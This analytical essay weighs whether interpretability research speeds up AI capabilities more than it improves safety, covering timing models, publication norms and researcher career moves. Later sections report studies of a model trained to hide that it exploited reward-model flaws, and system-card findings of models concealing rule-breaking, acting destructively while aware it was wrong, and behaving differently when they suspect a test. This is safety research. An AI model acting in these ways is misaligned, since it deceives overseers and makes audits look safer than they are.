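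Payor's argument does expose a weakness in how the calculation uses the elasticity. The value is as low as 0.31 partly because capability researchers crowd around the same ideas. Interpretability researchers look at networks differently and are less likely to duplicate others' work, so their capability insights may be less affected by crowding. Accounting for this would at most triple the estimate. Payor was not very concerned about safety researchers who quietly pursue their own ideas. He worried more about those who seek prestige at the leading companies by making transformative ideas work, or who try to persuade the wider field to try more varied designs.

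### Norms for a whole field

In a separate discussion, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, gave the example of the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen does not seem to be trying to advance AI capabilities, yet several deep learning researchers had told Habryka that Branwen's writing influenced them. Habryka's opponent doubted that Branwen accounted for even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities. Habryka replied that almost no individual accounts for that much, but that norms about what to publish could change the speed of capability progress by something like 10 per cent. He then connected that figure to the risk of extinction.

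He is right that one person's small effect does not excuse a field's behaviour. But the calculation above already covers the whole field, so adding up many small contributions does not change the result. For interpretability to make AI progress 10 per cent faster at an elasticity of 0.31, it would have to contribute as much as a 36 per cent increase in the capability workforce. The field has 2.4 per cent of the researchers, so each would need to be about 15 times as useful for capabilities as someone working on them directly.

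A small field could still speed up AI substantially through a breakthrough. Progress that runs 10 per cent faster for ten years saves about 11 months, roughly as much as a tenfold efficiency gain. Habryka's figure is therefore plausible for interpretability only if publication norms would determine whether the field causes an advance of that size. He also noted that machine learning courses use Chris Olah's articles, an influence that a count of papers leaves out.

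His opponent agreed that publication norms could substantially affect capabilities, but thought they would also affect interpretability and that the proposed restrictions would do more harm than good.

### Research by AI agents

These calculations all treat people as the input to research, which was a fair approximation until recently. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of authors explains nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers. More authors still accounted for most of the growth between 2022 and 2025, when many scientists began writing with language models, although output per author rose modestly. ICLR (2026) has since reported 19,525 submissions, up 68 per cent from 11,603 the year before, but these totals do not show how much of the increase came from new authors and how much from more papers per author.

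The number of papers is also a poor measure of what happens inside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as a plan built on "closing the loop", with AI systems improving AI systems. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In a company that works this way, a team's output depends on how much computing power its agents get as well as how many people it has, so an interpretability team of 40 could do the work of several hundred.

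That need not raise interpretability's share, s, which stays the same if capability teams get agents in the same proportion. But r could rise or fall. Agents can quickly try out an interpretability finding in many training runs, which makes the finding more useful to developers. They also make blind trial and error much easier, and in Olah's experience trial and error already tended to improve models more than understanding them did.

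Faster research also shortens the period over which any advantage accumulates. If agents compress ten years of progress into two, an extra 0.07 per cent saves about half a day instead of 2.7 days. Each day might matter more, though, because people would have less time to prepare. Headcount was always a rough measure of research effort, and for the leading companies the share of computing power spent on interpretability would now be a better one.

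### Why the safety gains do not shrink in proportion

Interpretability is not worthwhile just because it speeds up AI only a little. If the field's size reduced the safety gain S and the acceleration A by the same proportion, S − X·A would keep its sign. Stephen Casper, another researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought much mechanistic interpretability might matter little to engineers for either safety or capabilities, especially if powerful AI arrives soon.

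But interpretability is a small part of AI research and a large part of safety research. Without it, the three conferences would have accepted about 1 per cent fewer papers from 2019 to 2026, but 28 per cent fewer safety papers. Suppose every safety paper is equally useful and Christiano's elasticity also holds for safety. Adding 657 interpretability papers to the other 1,671 safety papers then raises the rate of safety progress by

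(2,328 / 1,671)^0.31 − 1 ≈ 11%

If the same papers are a tenth as useful to capabilities as direct work, they speed up capability progress by 0.04 per cent, so ten years of progress takes a little over a day less. Speeding up safety progress by 11 per cent is worth losing that day unless X is very large.

The elasticity is probably higher in safety, which would increase the 11 per cent. People in a smaller field duplicate less of each other's work and have more easy questions left to answer. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found only nine papers on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it has harmful goals) and five on model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them). A tenth paper on control is likely to teach people more than another paper on making transformers efficient.

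The argument from untouched problems supports interpretability less than it supports neighbouring branches of safety, because interpretability is the most crowded branch. A researcher who finds the argument convincing may have more reason to work on control than on interpretability.

The 11 per cent estimate also depends on safety progress coming in small steps. If detecting deception requires enough understanding to write GPT-2 by hand, a small field could work for years and make AI hardly any safer, while its partial findings still helped people design better models. The misuse probes in Gemini are evidence that some purposes require less understanding, since they became useful without anyone understanding the model as a whole.

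## When the safety benefits and the capability costs arrive

Interpretability research can help safety more than it advances capabilities and still do harm if the capability gains come first and the safety benefits arrive too late to use. Some researchers expect the capability gains to come first.

### The ordering claim

Nate Soares made the best-known argument of this kind in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to change humanity's prospects, its researchers would find serious capability improvements before they averted a disaster. He thought they would have to stop publishing at some point before then. He did not want them to stop yet, because secrecy would slow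 the field's growth and he thought open research aimed directly at capabilities was a far more pressing problem.

The argument assumes that large capability gains take less understanding than protection against a dangerous AI does. Lucius Bushnaq gave this some support in Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which collects several researchers' opinions. He expected that detecting deception would take enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this understanding would carry a high risk of massive capability gains. Some gains might also come earlier, because each partial insight can improve an architecture a little, while a deception detector that fails half the time may be of little use against a system that is trying to evade it.

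A commenter under the post whose views resemble Bushnaq's went further, arguing that knowledge about neural networks is "all one tech tree". Quantum mechanics did not divide neatly into one part for bombs and another for reactors, and the commenter expected the same of the theory of neural networks. Directing a powerful AI at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who learns how to direct one will have learned most of what is needed to build one along the way.

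The comparison with physics supports the idea of shared foundations, but it offers little evidence about the order in which applications arrive. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb, although the people who built the reactor were working towards a bomb.

Whether the safety benefits or the capability costs arrive first may also depend on the safety use. Soares and Bushnaq are talking about protection against a capable system with bad intentions, which nobody has yet shown to work, rather than simple tools like Gemini's misuse probes. The dates so far fit their claim, since the H3 paper appeared in December 2022, about three years before Google DeepMind described its probes in production. This is weak evidence, because both effects were modest and came from different branches of the field.

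Soares's advice works only if researchers notice when their work is becoming dangerous. The commenter doubted that they could, and thought people would learn which purpose an insight served best only years after it was published. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change how people design and train models, while probes carry less and finding another circuit carries very little. They advised researchers to show risky work to a few trusted people first, since a team can publish a result later but cannot take it back. Bushnaq wanted vetting and confidentiality agreements in place early, because setting them up near the end would waste time when it was most valuable.

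Secrecy could also delay the safety benefits that Soares wants to protect. The online writer 1a3orn pointed out, in a comment on Soares's post, that interpretability produces software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it.

### What a clean record can show

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability's effects on safety and capabilities are proportional. If so, the small number of capability gains so far is little reassurance.

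Bayes' rule shows how little the record should change anyone's mind. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that mature interpretability will greatly speed up AI and that it won't. If it will, suppose there was a 20 per cent chance of seeing a large capability gain by now, while the tools were still weak. If it won't, there was no chance of seeing one. After a period with no such gain, the probability that mature interpretability is dangerous is

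(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

which is hardly lower than the original 50 per cent. Had there been a 50 per cent chance of an early warning, the answer would be 33 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the field's modest safety record. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment, mostly because people were not yet very good at it. If so, its early failures on safety are also weak evidence about what better tools could do. But Nanda also said that if researchers remained this bad at interpretability, they should give up and do something else.

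If the safety benefits and capability costs were strictly proportional, they would rise together from the start, which contradicts the claim that the costs come first. Anyone who holds both views has to give up one of them or explain why the proportion would change.

### Olah's bet

By 2019 Chris Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post based on long discussions with him, explains why he still bet that the benefits would be larger.

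He thought the main uncertainty was whether people who design models by understanding them could beat automated methods that simply try many designs. If they can, interpretability speeds up AI, but it also leads developers to build systems they understand, which he expected to help alignment significantly. If they can't, interpretability loses this benefit but doesn't cause the acceleration either, and developers can still use it to audit models. Let q be the probability that deliberate design wins, D its benefit for safety, C the cost of the acceleration, and U the benefits that come in either case, such as auditing. Then

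net effect = U + q(D − C)

The bet succeeds whenever D is at least as large as C. If D is smaller, the bet fails only when q(C − D) exceeds U.

Olah had a reason to expect a large D. He hoped that partly understanding a model would make ignorance about the rest of it look alarming. Similarly, people who have only built bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done the analysis.

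The weakness of the bet is that D and C need not arrive together. D requires much of the field to change how it works, while C requires only one good idea at one company. H3's design drew on a diagnosis and a test from interpretability, but its models were then trained in the usual way, so the design improved without anyone understanding the resulting models any better. AI agents have also made automated search much stronger than it was in 2019. That lowers q, which reduces both the acceleration and the benefit of deliberate design, so the bet now depends mainly on auditing.

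Auditing may become harder once models surpass human ability. Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached that level, because they would form cleaner versions of the concepts people use. Beyond it, he expected them to become harder to interpret, because their concepts would be just as clean but alien to people. The post reporting his views suggests that this decline might only reflect the limits of a human investigator, and that a person with AI assistance could keep up for longer. If Olah is right and assistance doesn't prevent the decline, an auditing tool that arrives late will also work less well.

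### Shorter timelines and work that can wait

Some people think the case for publishing interpretability research gets stronger the closer powerful AI is. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, for example, expected a solution to superposition to help alignment in the short term but to be net negative if artificial general intelligence was still far away.

This makes sense if capability insights take time to have an effect. The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020, so a design idea published today might do little to speed up a system that arrives next year. But safety tools take time too. Short timelines strengthen the case for publishing a better probe, which a developer can use within weeks, much more than the case for publishing a theory that needs five more years of work before it protects anyone. The same commenter therefore wanted researchers to study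 models' values directly instead of trying to understand networks in general. Someone replied that broad research is more likely to help with problems nobody has thought of yet.

Paul Christiano thinks much safety research on more capable models can wait. He told Hendrycks that most of the apparent value of doing it early comes from easy findings that researchers could make just as well later. He still thought it somewhat better to have them early, but warned that people tend to overvalue being first. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people are working with systems much closer to posing a risk, because those systems can show realistic forms of deception.

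If he is right, much early interpretability research makes the useful tools available sooner, but by less time than the research took. For example, if a team spends a year mapping circuits in a small model, and a later team with AI agents could repeat the work in a month, the year of research has saved only a month. This doesn't apply to findings that other research has to build on, because delaying them delays that research too.

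### An illustrative timing model

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive at some point in the next 120 months, and every month is equally likely. A research project makes a safety tool ready 12 months sooner, in month 48 instead of month 60. This matters only if dangerous AI arrives between those dates, which has a probability of 12/120, or 10 per cent. If having the tool cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, then

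gain = 5 × 12/120 = 0.5 points

The project also speeds up AI by half a month. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 points of risk, then

cost = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points

The gain is ten times the cost. Any one of the following changes reverses the sign:

| Change to the example | Gain | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| The work saves only one month on the tool | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
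| The tool cuts risk by only 0.3 points | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| The tool is ready after month 120 in either case | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| The work speeds up AI by 11 months | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

Christiano's point about work that can wait corresponds to saving only one month, which makes the net effect slightly negative even though the acceleration is small. The tool might cut risk by only 0.3 points if it mostly catches problems that other checks would have caught. It could also lose its value over time if developers trained their models against it, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned.

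If Bushnaq is right, the tool could arrive after month 120, because the understanding it requires may be more than ten years away. A tenfold efficiency gain would accelerate AI by about 11 months if nobody else would have found it. With the other numbers unchanged, the project breaks even at 5 months of acceleration, so the probability of such a gain would have to be above about 45 per cent for the project to be harmful on average.

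Even if the ordering claim is true, the net effect is not necessarily negative. The project would still do good if the half-month of acceleration came years before the tool was ready. The order matters only if the early capability gain is large or leaves too little time to finish the tool.

Five months is a large acceleration compared with estimates for ChatGPT. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Oliver Habryka, who argued with him in the comments, guessed that ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Even 16 weeks would mean a loss of only 0.37 points in this example. However, Habryka was at least as worried about new competitors joining the race, which a count of months leaves out.

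The calculation also applies to 1a3orn's case for openness. He preferred a future with good interpretability software for everyone, even if capabilities were six months further ahead. At 0.1 points a month, six months adds 0.6 points of risk. Even if the software was certain to be ready in time, it would have to cut risk by more than that to produce a net benefit.

### The cost of a lost month

The figure of 0.1 points a month depends on an assumption about how much preparation reduces the risk. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 120-month period, and preparation over the whole period would reduce the risk by P points, then arrival one month earlier raises the risk by P/120 points on average. An increase of 0.1 points a month therefore means that ten years of preparation would cut the risk by 12 points. The increase cannot be above 0.83 points a month, because P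 cannot be more than 100. Even at that maximum, arrival half a month earlier would raise the risk by 0.42 points, slightly less than the 0.5-point benefit in the example.

One of the few guesses to compare this with comes from a commenter on *A note about differential technological development* (2022), an earlier post by Soares. The commenter guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build general AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. Going from six months to twelve would then be worth roughly 0.08 to 0.17 percentage points per extra month, and going from five years to ten about a tenth as much per month. By this estimate, 0.1 is reasonable if that period is short and too high if it is long.

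Soares himself thinks losing time can do far more harm, because some research has to happen in sequence. In his toy example, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If general AI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because the 24 years left are too few to finish the 25-year pieces.

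The example gives such an extreme result because it fixes the date just after the deadline. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years, losing two years would reduce the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points. If failure to finish always meant catastrophe, each month lost would add 0.17 percentage points of risk, which is close to the figure in the timing model. So Soares's conclusion depends on how confident someone is that the date is close to the deadline, and on whether the research has to happen in sequence.

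Interpretability doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories. He thought many people with good transparency tools could study an artificial mind in parallel, which suggests much of this work can wait. But the tools and concepts have to exist first, and one commenter pointed out that finding a good way to interpret transformers may itself be sequential work.

Lost months also differ in value. Christiano did not think that bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. He also thought that holding back progress makes later progress faster and more abrupt, which undoes most of the benefit. A single efficiency gain from interpretability mostly moves the whole schedule forward, so the lost time comes from the present, but a tool that permanently speeds up research also shortens the final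 period, when Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen.

### The safety payoff so far

In the timing model, the gain depends on having a working tool. Olah's team at OpenAI had a test of progress that it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly changed an image model, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the model's mistakes.

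In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran a much more ambitious version. They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Some of the flaws were invented, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

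This was a success for auditing but weaker evidence for interpretability. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also search the training data, which contained documents about the invented flaws. A developer investigating a model that had become deceptive by accident would have no such documents to find. The original game, which allowed only interpretability tools, tested those tools more directly. *AuditBench* (2026) has since provided a wider range of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing techniques. The most useful comparison on such models would be how well the same investigator does in the same amount of time with and without access to the activations.

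Google DeepMind's team made such a comparison for sparse autoencoders in 2025. It tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the ones used in training. Simple probes trained directly on the activations did better than probes that used the autoencoder's features. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year it announced a wider shift to pragmatic goals, judging its methods by whether they help with safety-related tasks.

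*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this shift and argues that the field should either commit to understanding the machine or admit that it is trying to improve a metric. The danger is real, since a method can do well on a substitute task and fail against a model that is actively hiding something. But such tasks can also reveal what a field would otherwise miss. The autoencoder result showed that a much simpler method worked better on this problem than the human-readable features researchers had spent years on.

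Interpretability has nevertheless become part of how Anthropic assesses its leading models. The company reports the results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then looked for features that influenced its behaviour, including "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them.

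People wanted interpretability for cases like that, which anyone who read only the written reasoning would have missed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar finding for Claude Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and internal evidence indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence helps developers tell a misunderstanding from a knowing violation, which may need a different fix.

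In the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it had made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

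These figures come from an essay by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The omission is serious because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. Researchers could measure the effect by suppressing the relevant representations and running the same audits again. The scores also can't be checked against a known answer, as the teams' conclusions could be in the auditing game, where somebody knew the hidden objective. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 43 per cent are false alarms.

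Interpretability now gives developers information they would otherwise lack, but much of that information is a reason to trust other tests less. Its clearest practical success is still the misuse probe, which mainly protects against harmful users, whereas Soares and Bushnaq worried about harmful models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues that most interpretability research has not led to practical use, and that people should judge the field by the decisions and improvements it makes possible elsewhere.

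### Amodei's forecast

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, comparing it to an MRI scan.

The 2026 system cards show progress towards the 2027 goal. Investigators can read concealment and test awareness from a leading model's activations and connect them to its behaviour. But the goal is to detect most of a model's problems, and no one knows how many problems a real model has. The auditing experiment tested only a single planted objective. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model by 2025, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts,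 which would put the share found at about 3 per cent or less. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also both retreated from ambitious reverse engineering, which makes a full scan less likely to arrive at the early end of Amodei's range.

Better diagnosis would also speed up AI somewhat. Amodei noted that companies avoid using AI in some high-stakes settings because they cannot set firm limits on its errors, and that mortgage lenders may be legally required to explain their decisions. A tool that solved these problems would make models safer and open new markets for them. He said that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and he urged competitors to invest in it if they did not want that.

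By Amodei's dates, the scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the scan would be at least three years late, and in the timing model a project that brought the scan forward by 12 months would gain nothing. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that would not close a three-year gap.

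## Where interpretability's researchers come from and where they go

Interpretability also affects the risk from AI by changing what people work on. A researcher who changes fields brings years of future work to the new one, so a few career moves could matter more than many papers.

### Four kinds of move

Some capabilities researchers move into interpretability, and some newcomers enter AI through it. Interpretability also attracts people who would otherwise work on another branch of safety. Some interpretability researchers leave for capabilities jobs.

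To compare these moves, let v be the safety value of a researcher's year of interpretability work. Let k be the harm from a year of direct capabilities work, which is the acceleration it causes multiplied by the exchange rate X. As in the calculation from field size, r is how useful interpretability work is to capabilities compared with direct work. A year in interpretability is then worth v − rk, a year in capabilities is worth −k, and a move is worth the difference.

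| Move | Value per year | Usual sign | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| From capabilities to interpretability | v + (1 − r)k | Positive | Whether the convert still works mainly to improve models |
| From outside AI to interpretability | v − rk | Positive | Whether the newcomer stays |
| From interpretability to capabilities | −v − (1 − r)k | Negative | How much the new job speeds up AI |
| From other safety work to interpretability | v − rk − u | Unclear | The value, u, of the work left behind |

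k is probably less than a capabilities researcher's whole contribution. When someone leaves a capabilities team, the company usually hires a replacement, so the team loses only the difference between the two people. Likewise, when an interpretability researcher takes a capabilities job that another engineer would have filled, the team gains only the difference. Replacement therefore reduces both the benefit when researchers move from capabilities to interpretability and the harm when they move the other way.

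### The case for a large field

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah hoped in 2019 to change machine learning so that researchers would improve models by understanding them, and a large part of the field would catalogue what existing models do instead of building new ones. He would have to persuade current researchers to work this way or train new ones.

Olah thought current researchers had good reasons to switch to interpretability. They could do important work without much computing power, many easy discoveries remained, and the work resembled traditional science. But universities hired and promoted people for conference papers, mostly ones that beat a benchmark. He therefore founded Distill, a journal for visualisations and clear explanations of machine learning. It had interactive diagrams but was formal enough for academics to cite and take seriously.

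Distill's editors put the journal on indefinite hiatus in 2021. Interpretability kept growing anyway, and its researchers now publish many papers at the large conferences whose reward system Olah had wanted to get around.

Olah looked for new researchers in neuroscience and systems biology, where people already study circuits and pathways that nobody designed. He expected them to find funding and to have a much easier time running experiments. Unlike someone who switches from capabilities research, a neuroscientist who joins interpretability doesn't reduce the number of people working on capabilities. But if that neuroscientist later moves to a capabilities team, AI companies gain a researcher they might never have had otherwise.

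Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also wants a large and thriving field, with significant effort from academia. He accepts that it will include people who are excited about capabilities, and he considers "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He cares more about which work earns status. He wants researchers to admire work that teaches them something true about models, and would be sad if making models better became the prestigious thing to do.

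### What attracts capabilities researchers

Olah's interviews give reason to doubt that a larger field would keep the culture Nanda wants. If researchers mostly want help improving their models, as Olah found, the field might attract the most converts just when r is highest, and many of them would join to improve capabilities.

By the formula for conversions, a convert does net harm only if

r > 1 + v/k

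Suppose a convert who cares about safety produces five times as much value as a year of capability work does harm. The conversion is then good unless interpretability makes that person more than six times as useful for capabilities as before. For a convert who cares only about better models, the value might be half the harm of a year of capability work, which lowers the limit to 1.5 times. Good tools could plausibly raise a developer's productivity by that much.

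The field's growth suggests that people also join for other reasons. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers almost quadrupled in 2025, when the field still offered developers few reliable ways to improve a model. But many of the new authors may have been students, whereas Olah had interviewed researchers at leading groups.

James Payor objected to seeking approval from people who work on capabilities, arguing that they will give the most prestige to whatever helps them go faster. When another researcher replied that excellent public work draws many people into useful interpretability research, Payor answered that it also inspires work like Hyena. He preferred invitation-only workshops and a community of people concerned about safety.

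Hyena supports his argument. Its designers borrowed an idea from interpretability and kept designing architectures, so the published work helped capabilities without converting them. Invitation-only workshops would reduce that risk but convert few people, because an organiser who followed Payor's advice would exclude most of the researchers whose conversion would do the most good.

### Interpretability as training for engineering jobs

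In a discussion on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka also raised the concern that mechanistic interpretability is the branch of alignment research that best prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering, which pays extremely well. He is confident that a sizeable share of young alignment researchers choose it partly for this reason. He thinks Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor internships and mentoring in interpretability because they know how to evaluate the work and expect these recruits to be more likely to move into capabilities research later.

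Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found it plausible that individuals use interpretability to build skills and then move to other jobs. He didn't think anyone at Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers hoping to convert them to capabilities work, or that this hope helped fund Nanda's mentoring, but he thought it could be an explicit motive for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Another participant suggested that people who already like machine learning engineering may simply be drawn to interpretability.

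The net effect depends more on what the researchers would otherwise have done than on the companies' motives. If Habryka is right about individuals, interpretability researchers get unusually good job offers from outside the field and will leave more often than, say, alignment theorists. But if many would have become engineers anyway, leaving only returns them to that career, and their years on interpretability are a gain.

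### Where trained researchers go

The most detailed career data come from MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. The data cover safety research in general, though many of the alumni who stay in research are interested in mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of those 72, 78 per cent worked on alignment, including 29 per cent who did so independently, and one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities.

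The capabilities figure is less certain than it looks. MATS first published it as 7 per cent, then corrected it because the count had included people from outside the period. Adding two late replies would make it 4.1 per cent, but MATS considers that figure unrepresentative because it leaves out other late replies. Of the three people involved, one described their work as start-ups that boost AI safety. The other two worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities.

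More than half of the alumni did not answer the 2024 survey, and people who had left safety may have been less inclined to respond. The survey found about 56 alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. Someone from MATS later reported that its career data showed a ratio of eight to one, in a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a post by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. The two counts may use different definitions, but an early survey will also miss people who leave safety later.

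An analysis for MATS breaks down 106 replies to a 2025 survey by cohort. Across all cohorts, about 95 per cent of respondents count as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a leading AI company. Most respondents must be in both groups, and the numbers don't show which of them work on safety, so the survey is of limited help. When asked what they had gained from the programme, participants most often named research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30), both of which would also help someone get a capabilities job.

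Most scholars in the spring 2024 MATS extension, which gave participants more time for research after the main programme, wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so within five months. By then 61 per cent were working full-time on safety and 17 per cent had no job. Another training programme, ML4Good, has about 400 alumni. Its founder writes in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of them now work in the field, but what the other roughly 250 do is not explained.

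Individual stories show that interpretability can lead people to other safety work. Bergal describes how Gabriel Wu attended an interpretability boot camp as a Harvard student, applied for an internship at Redwood Research, and eventually joined OpenAI's alignment staff. But she asked people whose work she considers valuable, so her examples cannot show how many others took a similar route into capabilities work.

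It is also unclear how much the programmes changed participants' careers. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many were probably going to try safety research anyway. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run. Many programmes score their applicants, so they could compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it and see where each group works 18 months later. Most of this information is on public professional profiles. Each cohort is small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. For interpretability, they would also need to record each applicant's research area and separate safety jobs from capabilities jobs at the same company.

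### How many departures cancel one conversion

In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety is worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that many capabilities researchers do inconsequential work such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left.

If k, the yearly harm from a typical capabilities researcher, is 1, the lower figure makes v equal to 5. With r set to zero for simplicity, converting one typical capabilities researcher is worth 5 + 1 = 6 a year. The number of departures that would cancel this depends on who leaves and for what job. In the table, one member of a leading company's pretraining team speeds up AI as much as 20 typical capabilities researchers, a number chosen only for illustration.

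| Person who moves to capabilities | New job | Yearly cost | Departures that cancel one conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise have stayed in interpretability | Typical | 6 | 1 |
| Would otherwise have worked outside AI | Typical | 1 | 6 |
| Would otherwise have taken the same capabilities job | Either | 0 | No number |
| Would otherwise have worked outside AI | Pretraining | 20 | 0.3 |
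| Would otherwise have stayed in interpretability | Pretraining | 25 | 0.24 |

One departure to a pretraining team could offset three or four conversions, unless the trainee would have done the same capabilities job anyway. MATS thinks most of its scholars would have worked in AI regardless, because the typical scholar is already a graduate student in a technical subject. Even so, the programme could do harm by making them better at capabilities work or helping them get more influential jobs.

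The result also depends heavily on v, the value of a safety researcher's work. The person from MATS who gave the 8-to-1 ratio now thinks one new safety researcher offsets closer to 100 typical capabilities researchers. If v is 100, a conversion is worth 101, and about five people would have to move from outside AI to pretraining to cancel it. Both ratios come from an organisation that trains safety researchers and has an interest in a high number.

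At the lower value, eight alumni in safety are worth 40 a year, twice the harm from one newcomer to AI who joins a pretraining team. If each of these nine careers had a one-in-four chance of depending on the training, the expected benefit is 10 and the expected harm is 5, so the net effect is still positive. It becomes negative if the training made much more difference to the person in capabilities than to the people in safety, which could happen if the safety researchers were already committed to the subject while the person in capabilities needed the training to get hired.

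A commenter on Bergal's post defends training programmes with a simpler calculation. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But risk can still increase when the ratio improves, for the same reason that Christiano rejected the uplift ratio. At his elasticity of 0.31, the programme speeds up safety research by 13 per cent and capabilities research by 1.5 per cent. Ten years of capabilities progress would take nearly two months less, and whether the extra safety progress outweighs that depends on X.

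Averages also leave out the people with the most influence. Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded, loosely speaking, as a result of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. The commenter thought those efforts have probably done serious net harm if the companies count as harmful. *What just happened?* similarly argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade.

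Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. She thinks a world without either would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them, and that today's programmes accelerate AI much less because so many other people and so much money are now involved.

Some interpretability researchers, such as Olah, are hard to classify. He helped found Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models and also employs one of the largest interpretability teams. Habryka suggests judging recruitment efforts partly by whether they send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that test, an academic field like the one Nanda wants looks safer than a programme whose graduates mostly join AI companies.

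Interpretability can grow outside AI companies more easily than some other safety research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said that researchers can do excellent interpretability work without the most advanced models. He thinks other areas, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, depend more on access to them. But he considers all safety work, including work done outside the companies, to be capabilities work too, because people want more capable AI once they trust that they can control it.

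### Researchers drawn from other safety work

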